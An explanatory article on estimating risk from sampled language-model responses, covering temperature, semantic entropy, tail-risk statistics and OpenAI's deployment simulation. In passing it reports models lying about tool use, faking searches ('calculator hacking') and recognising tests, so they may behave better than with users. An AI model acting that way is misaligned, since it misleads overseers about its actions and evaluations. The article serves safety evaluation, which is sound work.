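# Estimating risk for open-ended language model outputs from variation across sampled responses

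## What the variation between sampled responses can show

A large language model usually gives different responses when it is sent the same prompt twice. Often only the wording changes, but sometimes one response gives a safe dose of a medicine and the other a dangerous one. Repeated sampling means drawing several responses to one prompt (the number is usually written k) to estimate how likely the model is to go wrong on that prompt, and how badly.

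The method is simplest when a question has a known right answer, but much of what people ask for, such as advice, summaries, plans and stories, has none. In those cases, an evaluator can look at how much the responses differ or at how a judge (a second language model or a trained classifier) scores them. These two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about risk.

### How a model draws a response

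Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the input for the next step. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, where the next word is "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1. Out of ten responses, about three will say "cut". The rest of each response builds on the chosen word, so one random choice early on can determine what the whole response claims.

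Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$ the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the three probabilities above unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 turns them into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

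On ordinary servers, responses to the same prompt can differ even at temperature 0, where they should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, reports that 1,000 requests at temperature 0 for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The responses differed because of server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order gives slightly different sums. When the company's engineers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses matched.

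Testers cannot always choose the sampling temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 5 with any temperature other than the default returns an error.

### Tasks with no reference answer

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) sorts prompts by whether they leave out something the answer depends on, and by whether all the valid answers could be listed. "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025" is complete and has a finite list of valid answers. "Write a poem about AI" is also complete, but has no finite list. "Why do people lie?" has no finite list either, and it doesn't specify whether the asker wants psychology or philosophy. A program can check the Nobel list against a reference, which is impossible for the poem, though a reader can still judge whether the poem is harmful.

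Agreement among sampled responses does not show that a question has only one valid answer, because training may have made one of many answers far more probable than the rest. Kirsten and colleagues found little variety even when many answers were valid. In 100 responses about "a famous physicist", models named only about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia page, most often Einstein. In ten attempts to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have at least 200.

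### Disagreement as a warning, scores as evidence

One use of repeated sampling is to treat disagreement between responses as a warning that the model is unreliable on that prompt. The reasoning is that a model that has learned a fact puts most of its probability on answers that state it, so the samples agree, while a model that hasn't learned the fact spreads its probability over different guesses.

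Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested this on 130 prompts and four models. They drew five responses to each prompt at temperature 0.7, extracted the final answer from each, and computed the entropy of the answers:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of the five responses that gave answer $a$. The entropy is 0 when all five agree and $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ when all five differ. Semantic entropy applies the same formula to groups of responses that share a meaning, so it also works on free text.

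Researchers mostly report how well such a signal works as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen failure than for a randomly chosen success, with a tie counting as half. A random signal scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, suppose two prompts on which the model failed have entropies of 0.95 and 0, and three on which it succeeded have 0, 0 and 0.50. Of the six possible pairs, the failure at 0.95 is higher in all three of its pairs, while the failure at 0 ties in two and is lower in one, so the AUROC is (3 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 6, or 0.67.

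Arana and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The kind of task mattered more than the model. The AUROC was 0.96 on prompts that imposed a formal rule, such as returning valid JSON, and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions. Variation is a useful warning sign, but an AUROC measures only how well it ranks prompts. A model could fail on half of all prompts or on one in a thousand and have the same AUROC of 0.80, so the failure rate can't be determined from the AUROC.

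To estimate how often and how badly a model fails, evaluators can sample many responses and have a judge score each one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and drew 10,000 responses to each at temperature 1. A response counted as harmful if the judge gave it at least 0.75. With one response per request, generated by always choosing the most probable token, every model but one gave harmful responses to fewer than 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses, the number of requests that produced at least one harmful response rose by a factor of 6 to 60. A Llama model at first failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B but failed on more past 1,000 responses per request, so a buyer who compared them on a handful of responses would have drawn the wrong conclusion about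 heavy use.

The same effect appears at much smaller scale. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that responses to the same prompt flipped between refusal and compliance at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A test with one response per prompt misclassified 7.6% of the prompts.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) argues for keeping the two uses separate. Earlier studies of consistency in medicine, education and software found that it correlates only weakly with correctness. Most of those studies only describe consistency, so readers can't use them to estimate how many failures to expect under sustained use. Scoring the responses makes that estimate possible, but it requires running a judge on every response, and the judge also makes errors.

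### Three definitions of risk

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure a prompt's risk. Let $L$ be the severity of a randomly sampled response, for instance a harm score from 0 to 10.

- Expected loss is the average severity, $E[L]$.
- The probability of passing a severity threshold $t$ is $P(L \ge t)$. If the evaluator defines a failure as any response at or above $t$, this is the failure rate.
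- The average severity of the worst cases is the mean of $L$ over, say, the worst 5% of responses. Finance calls it conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) objects to relying on the expected loss alone: most generated text is normal, so an average can hide harm that appears only in the tail. The paper puts several measures into one formula,

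$$R = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(p)\,d\psi(p)$$

where $F^{-1}(p)$ is the severity that a share $p$ of responses stays at or below, and $\psi$ sets how much weight each $p$ gets. Equal weight everywhere gives the expected loss. Equal weight on the range from 0.95 to 1, and none elsewhere, gives the CVaR of the worst 5%. All the weight on one value of $p$ gives a quantile, the "value at risk". A quantile is the threshold probability read from the other end: the evaluator fixes the probability and reads off the severity.

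The meaning of any of these statistics also depends on which scores it is computed over. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harm, computes its statistics across prompts, so its CVaR is the average over the worst 5% of prompts. It separately lists the standard deviation across prompts as "volatility", which measures how unevenly a model's risk is distributed among them. In repeated sampling, spread is the standard deviation of the scores of several responses to one prompt. A model can have high volatility and low spread, or the reverse.

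Variation across responses can be a poor guide to risk. In the small example in the table, a judge has scored five responses for harm from 0 to 10, and the threshold for a failure is 7.

| Responses | Harm scores | Expected loss | Share at 7 or above | Average of worst fifth | Spread | Entropy of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dangerous advice five times | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
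| Four matching refusals, one set of harmful instructions | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Four matching sets of harmful instructions, one refusal | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Five different harmless poems | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |

Neither spread nor entropy flags the repeated dangerous advice, and entropy reaches its maximum for the poems, which are harmless. The middle rows have identical spread and entropy, even though the model nearly always refuses in one and nearly always complies in the other, because neither measure shows which behavior is more common. Expected loss can't distinguish five responses that each score a mild 2 from the four refusals and one disastrous response, because both sets have the same average.

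Small samples make this worse. If a model fails on a prompt one time in five, a sample of five responses will contain no failures about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and both the spread and the measured harm will be 0.

The case in the top row is common, at least on factual questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generate an answer by picking the most probable token at each step, and call it a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 sampled responses all mean the same thing as it. Semantic entropy separated ordinary, inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but not fewer self-consistent ones.

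*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a similar result with 50 responses per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its responses, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. Trusting answers repeated this often would therefore have led to a higher error rate with the larger model.

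Comparing answers with a second model's helps somewhat to catch errors that the first model repeats across samples. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made such a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But Ding found that GPT and Claude models shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance, so agreement between models doesn't prove an answer correct either.

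### Missing knowledge and the variety a task invites

The poems in the table differ because the task is creative. Researchers call this kind of variation aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the task or question, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) gives niche technical facts and events after the end of training as typical cases of epistemic uncertainty. More data or a search tool can reduce it. More knowledge would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, since a storytelling prompt, for example, has many equally good continuations. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can produce several valid responses even when its knowledge of the answer is complete.

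Sampled responses can vary because the model doesn't know the answer or because it knows many correct ones, and the variation alone doesn't show which. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses the request "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert". If a model knows 20 desert animals and gives each a probability of 1/20, a common uncertainty score, the negative logarithm of that probability, is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. For a question with only one correct answer, which the model knows, the score would be close to 0. Knowing more desert animals would therefore make the model appear more uncertain.

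*Why Don't You Know?* tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models, using 539 questions that were each written in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. Each method was scored by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the answers it rates most uncertain works no better than discarding at random, and 1 if doing so removes every wrong answer before any right one. Averaged over the models, every method scored lower on questions with several right answers than on questions with one. Semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and asking the model to state its own confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline, though seven of the methods improved slightly on Qwen-2.5-14B, one of the original five models.

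Vague questions caused the opposite error. Uncertainty scores stayed low even though no answer warranted confidence. The models almost never responded with a clarifying question and instead repeated one interpretation across samples, so the samples agreed.

Sampled responses can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are fair answers. A model that alternates between them looks unreliable but is right each time. In the paper's data, error rates rose with uncertainty on clear questions but barely changed with it on ambiguous ones. Giving the error predictor information about which questions were ambiguous improved its rejection ratio by more than 0.10 for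 some methods.

All of these experiments used short factual questions, so applying their results to advice or fiction is an extrapolation. There is also a theoretical reason to expect no better results there. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that consistency-based measures are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero, a condition that open-ended prompts practically never meet. Disagreement may still predict failures on these prompts, but an evaluator has to show that with labelled failures from the same task.

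## Choosing the prompts and the sampling settings

An evaluator who can collect 1,000 responses could draw one response to each of 1,000 prompts, or 100 responses to each of ten. The first option gives a good estimate of the average failure rate if the prompts resemble real use. The second shows how risky each of the ten prompts is but gives little information about the average.

### One response to many prompts, or many to a few

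Suppose a model fails on 1% of its responses overall. It might fail every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, or it might fail 1% of the time on every prompt. An evaluator who samples one response to each of 1,000 prompts would see about ten failures in either case and couldn't tell the two apart.

An evaluator who samples 100 responses to each of ten prompts will see about one failure per prompt if every prompt fails 1% of the time. If instead 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten is a failing prompt ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), in which case the evaluator will see no failures. If at least one is, at least 100 of the 1,000 responses will fail, and the estimated average failure rate will be at least ten times too high.

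Comparing several responses to the same prompt can expose failures that appear in only a few of them, but not a failure that they all share, such as the repeated dangerous advice in the earlier table.

Whether to sample more prompts or more responses per prompt depends on the question. A company that wants to know how many bad responses its users will see next month needs many prompts. A company whose product sends the same prompt thousands of times a day, or that is worried about a particular dangerous request, needs many responses to that prompt. That result applies only to the wording tested, since rewording a prompt can change its failure rate.

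### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI uses the many-prompts design to forecast how a new model will behave once it is released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off after a user's message and discard the rest.
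2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit over these responses to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior and have a judge label every response. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

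The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including harassment, sexual content, made-up facts and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, though it had improved the procedure after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

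The team compared the simulation's forecasts with one of OpenAI's existing tests, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on the nine kinds of disallowed content that both methods measure. In 13 cases the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%). When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16. Prompts chosen because they caused trouble before are useful for stress tests, but they're a poor sample of what users will send.

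OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and real rates of misbehavior across 60 combinations of a release and a kind of misbehavior. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because simply repeating the previous release's rates would also give a high one. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, and a kind of misbehavior that is common in one release tends to be common in the next. When Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with repeating the previous rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. Its advantage was clearer among the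 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it came closer on 8. For example, lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 responses, and the simulation had forecast 198.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous release's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess.

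To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own conversations. This removes any difference between old and new prompts, so any remaining error must come from how the responses were generated. Most of the largest errors, including this one, appeared to come from response generation. The team suspects that its sampling software differed from the software that serves ChatGPT users, and says it has since fixed this. Without that source of error, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

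Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations, it labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional test sets. A model that can recognize a test may behave better than it does with users, and sampling more responses would not correct for that.

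A forecast like this covers only the kind of use that the prompts came from. The sample left out business customers, developers who call the models from their own software, conversations with file attachments, and users who had opted out of having their data used to improve models. People may also ask a more capable model for different things. Rates often varied more within one release than between releases, which suggests sampling the most recent conversations, although changes to the system prompt during the same period make that hard to confirm. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

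Outside evaluators can't access private conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a failure that occurs 3 times in 100,000. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Estimates from WildChat are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not accurate enough for agents. For six kinds of misbehavior tied to tool use and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll measured errors about 37 times larger than for the rest, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

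### How many responses to draw per prompt

Deployment simulation with one response per conversation can't show which conversations are risky. *The Instability of Safety*, a study of refusals by Erik Larsen, instead sampled many responses to each request. It sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and with five random seeds at each. A seed is the number that starts the software's random number generator, so a new seed normally gives a new draw. Each model gave 20 responses to each request, for a total of 70,080. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

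According to the October 2026 revision, the 20 responses to a request received mixed labels for 18.4% of requests with Gemma 3 12B, the most stable model, and 27.7% with Qwen 3 8B, the least stable. These shares depend on the number of responses sampled per request. A model that complies with a request one time in ten has a 41% chance of giving mixed labels in 5 responses and an 88% chance in 20, so such figures are comparable between studies only if both sampled the same number of responses per request.

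The shares also depend on how partial compliance is labeled. For Llama 3.1 8B, 24.9% of requests had mixed labels. Counting partial compliance as compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4%, which removed more than half of the model's apparent instability.

Larsen then measured how many responses are enough. For each request to Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen treated the most common label among all the responses as correct, drew a smaller random sample of them, and checked whether the sample's most common label matched. The table gives the percentage of requests for which it did.

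| Responses per prompt | All temperatures pooled | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5 | 98.7 | 95.1 | 92.8 | 90.3 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 99.7 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| 5 | 96.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 97.8 | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | 100 | – | – | – | – |

The figures of 100 are uninformative because they come from comparing the full set of responses with itself. The other figures are somewhat too high because each sample is part of the set it is checked against. A sample of three out of five responses, for example, makes up most of that set.

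The paper's conclusion recommends at least three responses per prompt based on these results. The revised abstract varies the number by temperature, recommending one response at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

Three responses may be enough to learn what a model usually does, but the most common label is the wrong thing to measure when estimating risk. Suppose a model refuses a request in 18 of 20 responses and complies in the other two. If an evaluator draws three of the 20 at random, refusal will be the most common label 98% of the time. But 72% of the time, all three will be refusals, and the evaluator will record the request as safe. With five responses, refusal will always be the most common label, but 55% of draws will still include neither case of compliance. With ten responses, 24% of draws will include neither.

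If a model gives a harmful response to a request one time in ten, an evaluator needs 29 independent responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$). If 1,000 people sent that request, about 100 would get a harmful response, although the model would be judged safe by its most common label.

People who want a harmful response can also keep trying. Larsen estimated how many attempts a user would need on average for each of the 454 combinations of a request and a model in which at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. The median was two. Most of these failures were therefore not rare, and ordinary testing would have caught many of them. Requests that fail once in 100 attempts are mostly missing from the 454, since 20 responses would include such a failure less than a fifth of the time.

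The study has other limits. All the requests asked for something harmful outright, so the results may not carry over to disguised requests or to ordinary advice. The models were small. Some label changes came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical text.

An evaluator can combine the two designs by drawing one response to each of many prompts, then drawing many more responses to the prompts that failed or where a failure would do the most damage. The failure rates for those prompts should be estimated from the new responses only. If each of 1,000 prompts fails 1% of the time, about ten will fail in the first round, and each of those will have an observed failure rate of 100%. With many new responses per prompt, the estimates will be close to the true rate of 1%.

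### Matching the deployed system

A model's failure rate depends on the temperature, the system prompt (the operator's instructions that come before the conversation), the tools the model can use, and the software that runs it. If the test differs from the deployed product in any of these, it measures the failure rate of a different system. OpenAI's 21-fold error shows how far off an estimate can be even when the test uses the right model and real prompts.

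In the earlier example about interest rates, the word "hold" had a probability of 0.1 at temperature 1 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. If "hold" were the start of a harmful response, a test at 0.5 would produce it only a fifth as often as users would see it at temperature 1. A test at a higher temperature than the product uses would instead overstate the risk.

System prompts and tools also affect which responses are likely. A system prompt may forbid medical advice or give the model a persona that makes some refusals less likely. Larsen's tests used no system prompt, so the refusal rates apply to the models without one. Calculator hacking can occur only if the model has a browser, so a test without tools would have given a rate of zero.

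These choices can also change how models compare. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports that on every alignment benchmark tested, changing the test configuration alone could reverse which of two models looked safer. An evaluator comparing two products should therefore run each with its deployed settings and be suspicious of a small difference that disappears under another reasonable configuration.

Some differences in setup matter less. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* examined whether a model's refusals change when the server processes a request in a batch with others. In its local test, the safety label appeared to change in 0.51% of cases, but a closer review of 63 candidates found only 17 real changes in behavior, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. The paper still recommends testing refusals at the batch setting the product will use. This is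 easy for a company that runs its own servers, but customers of a commercial model can't control the batch setting.

### Temperature 0 and settings that no longer exist

Some evaluators test at temperature 0, hoping to get one stable response per prompt, but the Thinking Machines experiment showed that responses can still differ. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference in the last digit is enough to swap their order.

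How often responses to the same prompt differ at temperature 0 depends on the model. When Larsen compared five responses per prompt, all five were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Setting a seed doesn't prevent these differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draws, but the differences arise in the arithmetic before any draw.

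Thinking Machines' fix removes these differences but slows the software down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that engineers on the SGLang project later brought the loss down to about 34%. The slowdown may be acceptable when an evaluator needs to reproduce a particular failure. Most evaluators can instead save every response with its settings, since they may never be able to generate the same response again.

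Temperature 0 is the right setting only if the product uses it. If the product runs at a higher temperature, responses drawn at temperature 0 are the wrong sample, even if they are perfectly repeatable. A harmful continuation with a probability of 10% will almost never appear at temperature 0, however many responses the evaluator draws. The small variation that remains comes from near-ties and doesn't show how often less likely continuations would occur.

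Many current models, including Claude Opus 5, no longer let the evaluator choose the temperature. Anthropic also tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, which limit sampling to the most probable tokens. Some values of these settings return an error. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table that users compiled on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept these settings either, though GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning is switched off. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance.

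An evaluator who gets an error message at least knows that something is wrong. According to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google's guide states that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept a temperature setting but ignore it. An old test script that sets the temperature to 0 would still run on these models, but its results would be wrongly labeled as temperature 0. An evaluator can check for this by sending the same open-ended prompt 20 times at temperature 0. If the responses already differ within the first few words, the setting probably has no effect.

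If a provider no longer lets users set the temperature, the evaluator should draw repeated responses at the provider's default. This matters little for estimating risk, because every customer of that model gets the same default. However, the evaluator can't compare temperatures or raise the temperature to make unlikely responses appear more often.

The remaining settings need more care because their defaults can change between versions. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the model always reasons before it responds, and that the "effort" setting controls how much. The default effort is medium, whereas on Claude Opus 5 it was high. An evaluator who left the effort unset and changed only the model's name would be comparing the models at different levels of effort. It is safer to set the effort explicitly, at the level the product uses, and to record it with the exact model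 version and the date.

### Rerunning an agent from the start

For an agent, a response is one complete run, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Sampling many versions of a single step from a recorded run, such as the moment before a risky command, takes little compute and measures how often the model goes wrong in that exact situation, but not how often the agent gets into such situations.

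Small risks also add up over a run. If each of 100 tool calls had an independent 0.1% chance of deleting something important, about 9.5% of runs would include a deletion ($1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$). In practice the steps aren't independent, because an early command that fails may push the agent into a workaround that affects everything it does afterwards. The evaluator therefore can't calculate the risk of a run from the risks of single steps and has to run the whole task k times.

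Each run should start from the same state. If the first run leaves behind edited files or a finished solution, the second run is a different task, and its output no longer counts as another response to the same prompt. For a coding agent, this means restoring the code, files and any databases before every run.

Restoring everything is often impossible when the agent uses websites or company systems that constantly change. Letting an untested model act on the live systems isn't acceptable either, because the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' results. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

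The simulated tools were unconvincing at first. When a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. After that, the judge chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing. Simulated GPT-5.4 sessions also had similar rates of misbehavior to real ones. This is better evidence for the simulation than the judge's choices, because a simulation can look realistic to a judge and still leave out whatever makes the agent misbehave.

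The record of the original session helped partly because it included tool failures, such as a brief service outage. According to the team, unexpected failures often lead to misbehavior, so a test environment where every tool always works is likely to make an agent look safer than it is.

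## Measuring how far the responses disagree in meaning

Sampled responses rarely match word for word, so counting different strings would overstate how much they disagree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy of the three strings is 0.94. Combining the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects how unsure the model is. The paper calls this lower figure semantic entropy, and most later methods either refine it or are meant to get the same information with less computation.

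### The algorithm, with an example

The simplest version needs only the text of the responses:

1. Draw k responses to the prompt, typically ten.
2. Let the first response start the first group.
3. Compare each further response with one member of each existing group. An entailment model, which predicts whether one statement implies another, checks the pair in both directions.
4. If each response implies the other, put the new one in that group. If it matches no group, let it start its own.
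5. Divide the size of each group by k to get its share $p$, and compute the entropy $H = -\sum p \log p$ over the groups.

The entailment check has to run in both directions because a precise answer can imply a vaguer one without meaning the same thing. "It launched on 1 October 1998" implies "It launched in 1998", but the second doesn't imply the first. The entailment model also needs the question as input, since "Paris" alone isn't a statement and implies nothing.

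Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, mention a model that gave two different answers when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Suppose that six of ten responses name the protein KRAS G12C, which is correct, three name KRAS G12D, and one names something else. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

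The score is in nats because the logarithm is natural. It would be 0 if all ten responses agreed and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if no two did. The score describes the prompt, not any one response, so it would still be 0.90 if the six responses had named the wrong protein and the three the right one.

With ten responses, the entropy estimate tends to be too low because a small sample misses rare meanings. If a model gives one meaning 95% of the time and a second 5% of the time, the true entropy is 0.20, but about 60% of samples of ten will contain only the common meaning and give an estimate of 0. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) uses the Miller–Madow correction, which adds $(K-1)/2k$, where $K$ is the number of groups. In the example with three observed meanings, this adds 2/20, for a corrected entropy of 1.00. The Good–Turing correction estimates the total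 number of meanings as $Kk/(k-n_1)$, where $n_1$ is the number of groups with a single member. For the same example, it gives 30/9, or 3.3 meanings.

Neither correction changes anything when all ten responses agree, which is when a missed meaning matters most. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy with the Good–Turing estimate on GPT-5.4. Using the estimate changed the AUROC (the chance that a failure scores higher than a success) by no more than 0.025 on any of seven datasets.

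### What the original tests found

Kuhn and colleagues' own version weights each response by the probability the model assigned to it, instead of counting every response equally. They sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Their version had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Counting the different meanings among the ten answers gave 0.79 and 0.66. The ten answers to a trivia question had 3.89 different meanings on average when the model got the question wrong, and 1.89 when it got it right.

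Grouping responses by meaning introduces errors. Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 generations and measured their entailment model's accuracy at 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

Farquhar and colleagues extended the tests to 30 combinations of model and dataset, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The counting version in the steps above did about as well as the weighted one, so the method also works on commercial models that don't reveal probabilities.

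The paper covers only what it calls confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. It explicitly excludes errors that a model makes every time, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

### Splitting long responses into claims

Grouping whole responses doesn't work well when they're long. Two essays hardly ever imply each other in full, so each would be in its own group, and the entropy would be at its maximum whether the essays were accurate or not.

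*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) checks each sentence of one main response against other sampled responses, and treats a sentence as suspect if the others contradict it or don't support it. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists five ways to compare them: similarity between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), overlap in word sequences, automatically generated questions, an entailment model, and a prompt to a language model. In the original tests, which used 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, the prompt was clearly the most accurate but required a lot of computation. One weakness of checking whole sentences is that a sentence can contain both true and false claims.

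Farquhar and colleagues went down to single claims. They first considered regenerating each sentence of a biography several times and comparing the results, but the new sentences were often about something else, such as the person's family instead of their profession. That variation reflects uncertainty about what to mention next, not about the facts. Their solution was:

1. Have a language model split the biography into factual claims.
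2. For each claim, have it write questions that the claim would answer.
3. Have the original model generate three new answers to each question.
4. Compute the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and average over the questions about that claim.

The test used 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who are on Wikipedia but have little written about them elsewhere. The researchers labelled each claim true or false by hand. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two methods that ask the model to judge the claim.

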